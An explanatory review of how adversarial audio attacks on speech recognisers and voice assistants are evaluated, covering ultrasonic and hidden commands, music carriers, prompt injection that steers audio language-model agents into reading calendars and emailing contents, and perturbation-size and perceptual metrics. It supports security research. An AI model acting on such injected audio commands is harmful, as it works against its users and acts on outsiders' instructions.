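# Measuring whether people notice adversarial audio, and comparing defences for voice assistants

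## Attacks on voice assistants and what an evaluation has to show

Adversarial audio is sound that someone has made or altered so that a speech system produces an output its user did not intend. A dictation program may transcribe an ordinary-sounding sentence as a different one, or a smart speaker may carry out a command that nobody in the room noticed. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems*, date the first successful deception of a speech recogniser to 2015 and of a speaker recognition system to 2018. Attacks have since extended from transcription software to assistants such as Siri and Alexa, and recently to AI agents that take spoken requests and operate other software.

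These attacks matter mainly because people nearby may not notice them. If everyone in the room can hear and understand the command, the attack is little different from speaking it aloud, and the owner can intervene. An evaluation of an attack or a defence therefore has to measure whether people notice and understand the command, as well as how the device responds.

### From the microphone to the action

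Suppose a user says "unlock the front door". The microphone turns the sound wave into a voltage, an amplifier strengthens it, and a converter samples it as a series of numbers. Software then picks out the stretches that contain speech and removes frequencies that matter little for understanding it. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) put the remaining band at 300 to 3,400 Hz in *Sok*, a survey of voice-controlled systems.

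The next step, feature extraction, replaces the waveform with a much smaller set of numbers. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), an earlier survey of attacks on speech and speaker recognition, describes the usual method. The software cuts the signal into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds and measures the strength of each frequency in each frame. It regroups the frequencies on a scale that follows human pitch perception, takes logarithms to imitate how people perceive loudness, and keeps the components that carry most of the information. The pitch scale, known as the mel scale, converts a frequency *f* in hertz to *m* = 2595 log₁₀(1 + *f*/700), so 1,000 Hz becomes about 1,000 mel and 8,000 Hz only about 2,840. These steps imitate the ear only crudely, and two sounds that a person would never confuse can have similar features.

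A neural network takes the features and computes a probability for every character at each frame. The raw output is untidy and may read "llo-ockk" for the word "lock". A decoder compares candidate strings and picks likely words. A language component then identifies the user's request, and the assistant acts on it, in this case by sending a signal to the lock.

Some assistants also use speaker verification, which compares the voice with a stored sample of the claimed user and accepts it if the similarity passes a threshold. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications*, point out that speech recognition is designed to even out the differences between people's voices, while speaker recognition depends on them. A command that the recogniser transcribes correctly may still fail the voice check, so an evaluation that leaves the check off tests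 an easier target.

Adversarial audio enters at the start of this path but can exploit different stages. Ultrasonic commands depend on the microphone's electronics, while noise-like commands depend on the information that feature extraction discards. Small changes to speech or music mostly depend on the neural network, whose output can change even when a person would hardly notice a difference. A researcher who feeds the sound in as a file does not test the effects of the loudspeaker, the room or the microphone.

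### Assistants built on audio language models

Newer assistants are built around a large language model, the kind of system behind text chatbots. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, distinguish three ways of connecting the model to sound. A text-mediated system keeps the speech recogniser used in older assistants and passes its transcript to the language model. A latent-bridging system passes the continuous output of an audio encoder to the language model through an adaptor. A token-native system converts sound into discrete units, which the language model processes in sequence, much as it processes pieces of text.

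Without an intermediate transcript, there may be no text to inspect for tampering and no transcription errors to count. The same channel can also carry both the user's instructions and the material they want processed. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, consider a user who asks an assistant to transcribe a meeting or identify a piece of music. An outsider who has altered that recording can steer the assistant without addressing it directly. Some of the models they tested can search the web, download files, read a calendar and send email, so an attack can do more than cause a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues add that assistants with long-term memory may carry false information into later conversations, though they found few studies that follow an attack on such an assistant from the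 initial sound to the resulting action.

### The main kinds of adversarial audio

In the standard example, an attacker slightly alters a recording of speech so that the system transcribes it as something other than what the speaker said. The difference between the altered recording and the original is called the perturbation.

Noise-like hidden commands need no innocent original. They sound like static or garbled speech, yet a recogniser extracts a command from them.

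Ultrasonic commands use frequencies at or above the upper limit of human hearing, typically 16 to 40 kHz according to *MetaGuardian* (2025), a paper on a defence for voice assistants. They work because the output of the amplifier behind the microphone is not exactly proportional to its input. This distortion creates a low-frequency copy of the command in the electrical signal, so the command becomes speech only inside the device.

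Music and everyday sounds can also be carriers, meaning the sounds that hold the alteration. In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) collected 26 pop, rock, rap and soft songs to test as carriers for 12 commands such as "turn on GPS". Chen and colleagues made their alterations resemble the natural echo of a room.

*Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also includes commands spoken very fast, in a dialect or in a foreign language. These stretch the category because they are perfectly audible, but the user may not understand them even though the assistant recognises them.

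Lan and colleagues rank three kinds of audio from least to most imperceptible: noisy, clean (people hear nothing wrong with the recording) and inaudible. The ranking is questionable because each kind has to achieve something different. For example, a burst of static does not have to pass for anybody's speech, and an altered song can be audible.

### Four claims behind the word "imperceptible"

The strictest claim is that a listener cannot tell the altered recording from the original. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes this in its definition of an adversarial attack. Testing it requires playing listeners both recordings, for instance in an ABX test, where a person hears A, B and X and says whether X is A or B. Guessing gives 50% correct. Studies often test a weaker claim. In the *SirenAttack* study (2019), 200 native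 English speakers recognised the original word in 92.0% of altered clips and 93.5% of untouched ones, and none heard the attacker's word. This is good evidence that the original word survived, but 10.5% of participants found the altered clips noisy, which suggests that some people could have told them from the originals if asked to compare.

A different claim, that the listener hears nothing at all, applies to ultrasonic commands, but even there it needs checking. The conventional upper limit of hearing is 20 kHz, so the lower part of the 16 to 40 kHz range falls within it. Liu and colleagues reported their volunteers' ages because sensitivity to high frequencies varies with age. All 20 volunteers were aged between 20 and 40, so the results don't show what a teenager would have heard.

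Another claim is that people hear a sound but no command. In *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant* (2018), 17 listeners transcribed 12 nonsense-sounding clips that had worked on the assistant. Three made out "turn on light" in one clip, and nobody recognised any other command or the wake-up phrase. Eight found no meaning in any clip, while others wrote unrelated words, such as "hands off the yacht".

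In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) asked 25 listeners per clip whether they heard anything abnormal, whether they heard words once told that a voice was present, and which of eight phrases it was. For five of the six clips, only one or two listeners picked the right phrase, while guessing would give about three. Yakura and Sakuma conclude that the clips "sound like mere noise and are almost unnoticeable to humans", but these are two separate claims. The listeners' choices of phrase support "mere noise" but cannot show that people fail to notice the noise.

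The loosest claim is that listeners hear a change but don't find it suspicious. In *PhantomSound* (2023), 20 volunteers could report separately that a sound was normal noise, that it was strange, or that they understood its meaning. Most heard the perturbation at short range, but fewer than half thought it abnormal. The similarity scores in Chen and colleagues' study also fit this claim best, because the researchers compared their echo-like clips with a version of the original that had ordinary echo added. A good score therefore means that the clip resembles a recording made in an echoing room, which a listener could still tell from the original. Futurism nevertheless called the same audio "completely undetectable to the human ear" in a May 2026 news report, *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos*.

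Audio can meet one of these claims and fail another. In the listener study for *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024), people heard clips over loudspeakers and recognised only 3.68% of the hidden commands, even after a second hearing. The attack therefore hid its commands well, but the clips did not pass as untouched recordings: 71.58% of listeners labelled them "noisy audio" and only 13.16% "normal audio". The published answers do not show whether listeners who found the clips noisy also found them suspicious.

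Liu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by recording separately whether volunteers noticed something odd and whether they understood it. This revealed a difference that a single "imperceptibility" figure would have hidden. Over 600 judgements, short pulse-like sounds drew attention, while listeners often heard commands in dialect as a voice they could not understand.

### Describing the attacker and counting success

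A threat model is a stated set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, can do and wants. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who has the model's internal parameters and can alter a recording, but does not see or control the user's instruction. They report average success rates of 79% to 96% across types of misbehaviour. Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows nothing about the model's internals and plays sound near the user while the user is talking. They report an average success rate of 49% across eleven models and ten methods. These rates don't show which attack is better, because the two attackers have different powers and face different obstacles.

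An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack with it in mind. Abdullah et al. and Lan et al. both treat resistance to attackers who know nothing about the defence as the bare minimum.

"Over the air" means that a loudspeaker plays the sound and a microphone picks it up, whereas many experiments feed in a file. Results can differ greatly between the two methods, and also between room arrangements. With a loudspeaker half a metre from the device, Liu and colleagues saw mean success fall from 69% when the loudspeaker was directly in front to 28% when it was 90 degrees to the side.

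The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal:

attack success rate = successful attempts / all attempts

What counts as a successful attack depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong output, whereas a targeted attack must produce the output the attacker chose. For language-model assistants, the success rate of a targeted attack can mean either how often the model produces the exact text the attacker wanted or how often the intended behaviour follows. Chen and colleagues measured both. When they tried to make the model Voxtral-Mini read a calendar and then email its contents, the text appeared in 89% of trials but the full action succeeded in only 59%, largely because the model often asked the user to confirm before sending.

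Word error rate is a measure from ordinary speech recognition. It adds up the wrong words (*S*), missing words (*D*) and added words (*I*) in a transcript and divides by the number of words actually spoken (*N*):

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

If a system transcribes "unlock the front door" as "lock the front door", one word in four is wrong, so the word error rate is 25%, even though the command now means the opposite of what the user asked. Word error rate can also measure how well people understand a hidden command. The 2024 zero-query study compared what listeners wrote down with the hidden command and found a rate of 94.47% over loudspeakers and 72.41% over headphones. A high rate here favours the attacker, because it means people missed the command. Listeners evidently caught more of it over headphones, so results should specify the playback equipment.

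### What people notice and what the system does

Every study of adversarial audio therefore needs to measure both what people notice and what the system does. Both measurements should use the same sounds under the same playback conditions. If a clip fools a model when supplied as a file, and a quieter version goes unnoticed by listeners in a room, the study has not shown that either version can do both.

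An evaluation also needs to measure how well the voice assistant works without an attack. In Liu and colleagues' tests of eleven models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest average attack success rate, about 27%, but it completed only 42% of users' ordinary requests when it wasn't under attack. Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest attack success rate, completed 93%. Some of Flash-Lite's apparent resistance probably came from a general weakness at following spoken instructions.

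It also matters whether researchers test a model directly or through an application. Chen and colleagues attacked several models, including one from Microsoft. In a statement quoted by Futurism, Microsoft replied that the study had addressed the model directly, whereas developers can add protections in their applications. That is a fair limit on what the experiment establishes, but it does not show that any particular application would have stopped the attack.

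Methods for measuring what people hear have been less settled. A 2020 survey by Abdullah and colleagues named the lack of measures of audio intelligibility as an open problem. Some researchers had borrowed a distance measure from image recognition that ignores how hearing works, so a jarring sound could still receive a small value. Others used quality scores designed for telephone lines, which respond to faults that attacks do not cause, such as lost data packets. Listener studies did not cover all the factors that affect understanding, such as age, first language, hearing range, equipment and background noise. Abdullah and colleagues recommended building measures from psychoacoustics, the science of how people perceive sound. Better measures were still needed in 2026, when *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, a review of attacks that get audio models to break their safety rules,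 listed intelligibility, naturalness and audible artefacts among the things that future benchmarks should report alongside attack success.

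## Measuring the size of a perturbation

Researchers often support a claim that a perturbation is imperceptible by reporting a measure of its size. A program computes this size measure from the waveform alone, without a listener or a model of hearing.

At the common rate of 16,000 samples per second, a one-second command is a list of 16,000 numbers, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. In the formulas below, *x* is the original recording, *δ* is the perturbation and *n* is the number of samples. Some researchers write samples as whole numbers between about −32,768 and 32,768, and others as fractions between −1 and 1, so a limit of 100 on the first scale is about 0.003 on the second.

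### Norms, decibel differences and signal-to-noise ratio

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single sample:

‖*δ*‖∞ = max |*δ*ᵢ|

The L2 norm combines all the changes. It squares each one, adds the squares and takes the square root:

‖*δ*‖₂ = √(*δ*₁² + *δ*₂² + … + *δ*ₙ²)

The square of the L2 norm is the perturbation's total energy. It grows with the length of the recording, so the same L2 limit is stricter for a ten-second sentence than for a one-second command. The L-infinity norm avoids this problem but depends only on the largest sample.

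Neither norm depends on how loud the original is. The peak difference does, because it compares the highest point of the perturbation with the highest point of the recording:

peak difference = 20 log₁₀(max |*δ*ᵢ|) − 20 log₁₀(max |*x*ᵢ|)

The result is in decibels, a logarithmic unit in which 20 dB is a factor of ten in amplitude and 6 dB is about a factor of two. It is normally negative, and a more negative value means a quieter perturbation. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) adapted this measure from image research, which usually used the largest change to any pixel. *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech* (Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer, 2024) subtracts in the opposite order, so a higher value there means a quieter perturbation.

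The mean difference uses average magnitudes instead of peaks:

mean difference = 20 log₁₀(mean |*δ*ᵢ|) − 20 log₁₀(mean |*x*ᵢ|)

Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares average power *P*, the mean of the squared samples:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(*P*(*x*) / *P*(*δ*)) = 20 log₁₀(‖*x*‖₂ / ‖*δ*‖₂)

A higher ratio means the perturbation is quieter relative to the original. The "signal" is the whole original recording, including any noise already in it. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann, 2025) computed the ratio for recordings that already contained environmental noise. Adding more of this noise to the original would raise the ratio even if the perturbation stayed the same.

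Segmental SNR is a variant of SNR that computes the ratio for each short frame and averages the results. Scale-invariant SNR, which *SoundBreak* (2026) defines, first removes any overall difference in volume. Without that step, playing a recording at half amplitude counts as a large perturbation, with an SNR of only 6 dB.

All these measures are popular because they take very little computation and make convenient limits. Most are also differentiable, meaning that an optimisation program can work out how a small change to each sample would affect the total. A program can enforce an L-infinity limit by cutting back any sample that exceeds it, and an L2 limit by scaling down the whole perturbation. For a given recording, an SNR target is equivalent to an L2 limit. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) converts a target of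 *s* decibels into a maximum L2 norm of ‖*x*‖₂ × 10^(−*s*/20) for the perturbation. Peak measures are less convenient to minimise. Carlini and Wagner found that the optimisation tended to oscillate, so they minimised the squared L2 norm instead and set a limit on the peak difference.

Other pairs of measures have no fixed conversion. In one condition of *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), SNR stayed at 20.03 dB with a standard deviation of 0.02, while the L-infinity norm averaged 0.034 with a standard deviation of 0.011, about a third of the mean. Pizzi and colleagues reported both peak difference and segmental SNR for the same adversarial examples. The values were 35.4 and 18.5 dB for one recogniser, 27.2 and 9.3 dB for another, and 56.3 and 28.9 dB for a third. The gap between the two measures ranges from 17 to 27 dB, so a reader cannot calculate one from the other.

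### A worked example

For example, a one-second clip might contain 0.4 seconds of speech and 0.6 seconds of quiet background. On a scale from −1 to 1, the speech has a peak of 0.5 and a root-mean-square value (the square root of its average power) of 0.1. The background has a constant magnitude of 0.005, as does the perturbation, which lasts for the whole clip. This perturbation size is realistic because *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on a defence for audio language models, uses an L-infinity limit of 0.005 in what it describes as a standard set-up.

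The peak difference is 20 log₁₀(0.005/0.5), or −40 dB. The average power of the clip is 0.4 × 0.1² + 0.6 × 0.005² = 0.004015, and that of the perturbation is 0.005² = 0.000025, so the SNR is about 161, or 22 dB. The mean difference depends on the shape of the speech wave, but an average magnitude cannot exceed the root-mean-square value, which gives a lower bound on the mean difference.

| Measure | Whole clip | Speech only | Background only |
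|---|---|---|---|
| Peak difference | −40 dB | −40 dB | 0 dB |
| Mean difference | −19 dB or higher | −26 dB or higher | 0 dB |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 22 dB | 26 dB | 0 dB |

Between words, the perturbation is exactly as loud as the original background sound. The peak difference for the whole clip does not show this, because it depends on one loud instant of speech. Segmental SNR is a better measure, at 10 dB or less, but because it is an average, it does not show that the SNR is 26 dB during the words and 0 dB between them.

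This clip passes the peak-difference limit of −32 dB that some researchers have treated as acceptable, with 8 dB to spare, but it fails the limit in *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026). That paper used an SNR of at least 27 dB to keep perturbations "nearly imperceptible", and enforced it by capping each sample of the perturbation at √(*P*(*x*)/10^2.7), about 0.0028 for this clip. Even a perturbation at that cap would be only 5 dB quieter than the background between the words.

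### How −32 dB became a limit

The −32 dB figure was originally a description of results. Carlini and Wagner reported that their perturbations had a mean peak difference of −31 dB. Citing a 1997 textbook on signal processing, they wrote that this was roughly the difference between the ambient noise in a quiet room and a person talking. The 95% interval ran from −15 to −45 dB, so the loudest perturbations in that range had peaks nearly a fifth as high as the recording's. Their paper has no listening test, though they invite readers to listen to the examples.

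Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, repeated the quiet-room comparison for −32 dB. They tried five L-infinity limits between 100 and 400 on the whole-number scale, which gave mean peak differences from about −42 to −30 dB. The −32 dB figure came from a limit of 300, which gave the highest attack success rate on unseen recordings, 89%. It is not based on a measured threshold of hearing.

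*On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples* (Vadillo and Santana, 2020) shows how reported results came to be treated as a limit. After reviewing these papers and one other, Vadillo and Santana wrote that levels below −32 dB "are considered acceptable in these works", and then counted how many of their own clips met this threshold. Neither Carlini and Wagner nor Neekhara and colleagues had proposed it. Vadillo and Santana used the threshold in order to criticise it, but their wording is probably the clearest statement of the convention.

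The quiet-room comparison is weak support for a limit. MSD Manuals' *Sound Levels* lists normal conversation at 60 dB, a whisper or a quiet library at 30 dB, and the faintest sound people can hear at 0 dB, so a sound 30 dB below conversation is well within hearing. People may ignore the noise of a quiet room because it is steady and familiar, but they might still notice a new sound at the same level.

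The margin may also be thin. *WaveGuard* (2021), a paper on a defence, describes an L-infinity perturbation of 500 as "fairly perceptible". On recordings as loud as those of Neekhara and colleagues, 500 would correspond to about −28 dB, only 4 dB above the supposed limit. The description is the authors' own judgement, so it is at most suggestive.

### Measuring speech and background separately

Vadillo and Santana addressed this by measuring the vocal part and the background of each recording separately. They used one-second clips of single words such as "yes" and "stop". They defined the vocal part as the continuous stretch containing 95% of the clip's energy and treated the rest as background. For each part, they computed the peak difference and the mean difference.

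The perturbations looked very quiet when measured over whole clips. The average peak difference was below −40 dB for every category of clip except silence, and roughly 90% of clips or more passed the −32 dB limit. Almost all the vocal parts passed on both measures. In the background parts, the peak difference was still acceptable, but the mean difference exceeded −32 dB for the great majority of clips and −20 dB for about half. The study's listening experiment confirmed that people could detect many of these perturbations.

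The worked clip suggests why the two measures disagreed about the background. If the speech is evenly loud, the 95% rule leaves about 19 milliseconds of it in the background. This leftover speech raises the background SNR from 0 to 11 dB, and one high sample within it could bring the peak difference close to −40 dB again. The mean difference changes by less than 4 dB. Averages are therefore safer than peaks when the boundary is imprecise, and a stricter energy rule or a boundary marked by hand would be safer still.

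Vadillo and Santana's interpretation of their result is open to one objection, because they took the −32 dB limit from peak differences and applied it unchanged to mean differences. Speech has peaks far above its average, while a steady perturbation does not, so the limit is harder to meet on means than on peaks, even for the same sound. The whole clip in the worked example passes at −40 dB on peaks and fails at −19 dB or higher on means. This mismatch may explain some of the failures in their background measurements, although values above −20 dB are hard to dismiss on these grounds.

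The split also relies on the speech forming one block. A sentence with pauses needs several boundaries, and a song may have no background in this sense. The natural extension is to measure each frame, as long as researchers report the worst frames as well as the average.

### What size measures leave out

Shuffling the samples of a perturbation into random order can turn a low hum into a hiss, but it leaves both norms, the peak difference, the mean difference and the SNR of the whole recording unchanged. None of these measures depends on the order of the samples, which determines much of what people hear.

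How loud a sound seems depends partly on its frequency. According to HyperPhysics, an online physics reference, a 50 dB tone is barely audible at 100 Hz but clearly louder at 1,000 Hz. Perceived loudness also rises much more slowly than physical intensity. Abdullah and colleagues estimate that intensity must increase eightfold, or by about 9 dB, for a sound to seem twice as loud.

Whether people notice a perturbation also depends on masking, the tendency of one sound to hide another. A perturbation may be inaudible under a loud vowel but obvious in the pause that follows. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) therefore sets a different limit for each time segment and frequency band, based on how loud the original is there. Makarov and colleagues used an L2 limit for total energy and a separate masking model to control how that energy was distributed. *SafeSpeech*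 (2025), which adds perturbations to protect voices from cloning, supplements its norm limit with an intelligibility score and a comparison of frequencies, on the grounds that limiting sample values cannot fully represent perception.

Measures of total energy can mislead because they ignore timing. The perturbation in the worked clip has an L2 norm of about 0.63. Squeezing the same energy into 10 milliseconds would produce a burst with ten times the amplitude, which would sound like a sharp click instead of a faint hiss, but the L2 norm and the overall SNR would not change. The peak difference would rise to −20 dB, but a hiss of that amplitude lasting the whole second would have the same peak difference.

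A file also doesn't determine how loud the sound will be in a room. Audio software usually measures decibels down from the largest value that a file can store, whereas sound pressure level is measured up from a tone that is just barely audible, according to the signal-processing website DSPRelated. The volume control determines how one converts to the other, and changing it leaves every size measure the same. If a listener plays the worked clip with its speech at 60 dB, the perturbation is at about 34 dB, slightly above MSD Manuals' figure for a quiet library. Raising the speech to 80 dB raises the perturbation to about 54 dB. With the speech at 40 dB, the perturbation is at about 14 dB, and the room's own noise would probably cover it.

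Changes to pitch or rhythm cause a more basic failure, because subtracting one recording from the other no longer isolates what a person would notice. Delaying a steady 1,000 Hz tone by half a millisecond turns each peak into a trough. The difference between the two versions then has twice the amplitude of the tone, for an SNR of −6 dB, yet nobody could hear the delay. Speaking slightly faster or higher also puts the samples out of step, so the calculated perturbation is large whether or not the speech sounds natural. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks*, judge an amplitude limit inadequate on its own, and they list an attack that manipulates prosody, the pitch and rhythm of speech. Noise-like commands created from scratch have no original to subtract, so these measures don't apply to them.

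### Size as a reproducible limit

Carlini and Wagner conceded that their measure might be imperfect, but argued that any sufficiently small perturbation will be imperceptible. This is true but gives no threshold. A better argument for size measures is that anyone with the audio files can recompute the measures and get the same answer, which is not true of a listening test.

That makes these measures useful for comparing perturbations of the same kind, which doesn't require knowing what a listener would hear. SNR barely varied in *Hearing the Unspoken*, so no version of the attack did better simply by being louder. Neekhara and colleagues gave random noise the same L-infinity limit as their adversarial perturbation and found that the noise caused far fewer errors, so loudness alone could not explain the effect. *WaveGuard* uses limits of 500, 1,000 and 4,000 to look for the point at which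 each defence breaks. Pizzi and colleagues compared recognisers trained with and without noise. For one recogniser, the peak difference fell from 27.2 to 23.9 dB and segmental SNR from 9.3 to 6.7 dB, both of which indicate that the attack needed a larger perturbation.

Such comparisons still depend on using the same recordings. Vadillo and Santana's "silence" clips had an average peak difference of about −30 dB, while the categories containing speech averaged between −40 and −48 dB. Vadillo and Santana attribute the gap to the lower volume of the silent clips. A researcher who chose louder recordings could therefore report a better figure without making the perturbation quieter.

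## Hearing models and automatic quality scores

To account for hearing, researchers use masking models, which estimate how loud an added sound can be before people hear it, or quality scores, which estimate how good or intelligible speech sounds. Both replace listeners with a calculation, so they are useful only as far as their results match listeners' judgements of the sounds that attacks produce.

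### How a masking model sets a threshold

Even in a silent room, people cannot hear a tone below a certain level, called the threshold in quiet, which depends on the tone's frequency. A louder sound, the masker, raises the threshold at nearby frequencies. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) calculates the resulting threshold with a hearing model similar to the one in MP3 compression.

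Their program cuts the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, each starting 512 samples after the previous one. At 16,000 samples per second, a window lasts 128 milliseconds. The program then measures the strength of each frequency component. If *s*ₓ(*k*) is component *k* in the spectrum of a window of *N* samples, its level in decibels is

*p*ₓ(*k*) = 10 log₁₀ |*s*ₓ(*k*) / *N*|²

Because a file does not fix the playback volume, Qin and colleagues assume that the strongest component reaches 96 dB, and they shift all the other components, including those of the perturbation, by the same amount:

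level of original = 96 − max *p*ₓ + *p*ₓ(*k*)

level of perturbation = 96 − max *p*ₓ + *p*_δ(*k*)

Next, the program identifies as a masker each spectral peak that lies above the threshold in quiet and is the strongest component within half a Bark. The Bark scale spaces frequencies according to how the ear separates them. *Disappeared Command* (2022) explains that maskers at different frequencies hide regions of similar shape on this scale.

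For each masker, the program draws a curve, sloping down on both sides, that shows the level below which the masker hides other sounds. It adds these curves and the threshold in quiet to get a single masking threshold, θ(*k*), for the window. In theory, nobody can hear a perturbation that stays below θ(*k*) at every frequency.

If the perturbation rises above the threshold, the program calculates the average excess, counting components below the threshold as zero:

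average excess = mean of max(level of perturbation − θ(*k*), 0)

*An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) uses a similar average. Averaging can hide a large excess in one component. In a window of 2,048 samples, which has 1,025 components, a single component 30 dB above the threshold adds only 0.03 dB to the average, though it might be clearly audible as a whistle. The largest excess is therefore a useful second measure.

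### Why listeners can still hear masked perturbations

A perturbation described as masked is not always below the threshold. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) includes a setting that lets the perturbation slightly exceed it. Readers need to know the setting's value to interpret a claim of masking.

Even a perturbation that stays below the hearing model's thresholds may be audible. Qin and colleagues described their examples as "effectively imperceptible" based on a listening study. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, from 2025, cites their paper as one of two in which people could still detect masked perturbations. It therefore lowers every threshold by 12 dB, which cuts the permitted amplitude to a quarter. In its ABX test, the perturbations were generally imperceptible, but results varied between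 participants and recordings. The 12 dB margin is a practical correction for the model's errors and may not suit other recordings or listeners.

Timing is a likely source of error because the basic model sets one threshold for each 128-millisecond window, which can contain both a loud vowel and the silence before it. Loud sounds hide quieter ones shortly before and after them, an effect called temporal masking, which the 2025 study added to the model. Listeners are most likely to hear a steady hiss in longer pauses. Masking thresholds are normally lower than the level of the masker, so the perturbation in the earlier example, which was as loud as the background between words, would probably exceed the threshold there.

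The assumed playback level of 96 dB, which is very loud for speech, is another weakness. Loud maskers hide a wider range of frequencies than quiet ones, so a masking threshold calculated for loud playback may be too high when someone listens quietly. The threshold in quiet doesn't have this problem, because a perturbation below it at 96 dB will be even further below it at normal volume. The 2025 study instead converted the sample values directly to sound levels, which keeps quiet recordings quiet. For its simulated over-the-air tests, it also required the perturbation to stay below the threshold after room echo was added to both the perturbation and the speech.

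Defenders can use the same model. Before the recogniser processes a recording, *Dompteur* (2021) removes the parts that people should not be able to hear. In principle, this forces an attacker to use audible sound, but only if the model's hearing thresholds are right.

### What the quality scores were built to judge

A masking model predicts whether people can hear a perturbation. Most quality scores instead estimate a mean opinion score, the average rating listeners would give a recording, usually on a scale from 1 to 5.

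| Score | What it takes in | What it gives | What it was built to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PESQ | Original and altered recording | −0.5 to 4.5 | Speech over narrow-band telephone networks |
| POLQA | Original and altered recording | Estimated mean opinion score | Speech over newer telephone systems |
| STOI | Original and altered recording | 0 to 1 | Intelligibility of speech |
| NISQA | Altered recording only | Estimated mean opinion score | General speech quality |
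| DNSMOS | Altered recording only | Estimated mean opinion score | Output of noise-suppression software |
| UTMOS | Altered recording only | 1 to 5 | Synthetic speech |

NISQA, DNSMOS and UTMOS are neural networks trained on recordings that listeners had rated. UTMOS was trained on the output of 187 systems that generate speech or convert one voice into another, according to *Attacking UTMOS* (Huang and Toda, 2026). In a 2022 competition, its ranking of such systems had a correlation above 0.9 with listeners' rankings. This is only weak evidence of how it handles a natural recording with a slight adversarial hiss.

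These three scores are computed without the original recording, so they cannot estimate whether a listener could tell it from the altered version. An altered song could sound excellent and still differ obviously from the original. PESQ, POLQA and STOI do compare the two recordings, but they estimate the loss of quality or intelligibility, and a listener may notice a change that reduces neither.

### The status of PESQ and POLQA

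PESQ and POLQA come from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). ITU approved PESQ in February 2001 as recommendation P.862, *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (ITU, 2001). PESQ matches the level and timing of the two recordings, then uses a model of perception to compare them. ITU deleted the recommendation on 5 January 2024. It describes P.862 as out of date on the recommendation's status page and refers users to P.863, the recommendation behind POLQA.

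ITU's *电信标准化局第141号通函* (2023), the Chinese version of the circular that proposed the deletion, gives the reasons for it. PESQ was designed for purely narrow-band calls. It is unreliable when software stretches or compresses the timing of speech, fills in lost data or continually adjusts the volume, all of which are common in internet calls. The timing problem suggests that PESQ is a poor choice for attacks that change the rhythm of speech.

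According to the same circular, the original version of PESQ assumes a telephone handset that strongly weakens frequencies below 300 Hz and above 3,100 Hz. A hiss at 5,000 Hz would therefore have little effect on the score, though a person wearing headphones might hear it clearly. A later extension, which the ITU deleted at the same time, covers 50 to 7,000 Hz. A PESQ result is hard to interpret unless the study specifies the version.

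P.863 remains in force. As of April 2026, ITU's status page for *Perceptual objective listening quality prediction* (2018) lists the March 2018 edition and an April 2020 amendment as current. The amendment revises an appendix on speech recorded through the air, but only for narrow-band speech. The recommendation is still meant for assessing telephone systems. ITU's *Perceptual objective listening quality assessment* (2014), an earlier edition, describes its scope as telephony with a variety of coding, transport and speech enhancement technologies.

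Because of the deletion, researchers can no longer present PESQ as a current international standard. Old PESQ results are still valid and the software still works, and researchers still used it in 2026. Limited access also makes PESQ harder to use as a common measure. The 2025 denoising study left it out because PESQ's owners did not grant the researchers an academic licence.

### How well scores match listeners across carriers

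*Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (Duan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) compared several measures with listeners' ratings to find out which ones work for different carriers. The researchers made 90 altered clips from 30 speech recordings of 5 to 15 seconds, with 30 clips for each of three carriers. The first group had added noise, at signal-to-noise ratios between 0 and 30 dB. The second had pitch shifts of up to 25 semitones, just over two octaves, or speech at between half and twice the normal speed. The third had environmental sounds such as wind, engines, animals and music. The clips imitated the carriers that attackers use but were not working attacks.

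Thirty student volunteers compared the altered clips with the originals and rated how similar the speakers sounded, from 1 (very different) to 7 (very similar). The researchers then calculated the correlation between each measure and the ratings. In the table, a correlation of 1 or −1 means that the measure and the ratings lie on a straight line, while 0 means no linear relationship. Norms should have negative correlations, because a larger perturbation should lower the rating.

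| Measure | Noise | Environmental sound | Changed pitch or rhythm | All clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.25 | 0.23 | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| L2 norm | −0.77 | 0.09 | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| L-infinity norm | −0.67 | −0.54 | 0.07 | −0.41 |
| NISQA | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| The study's own score | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

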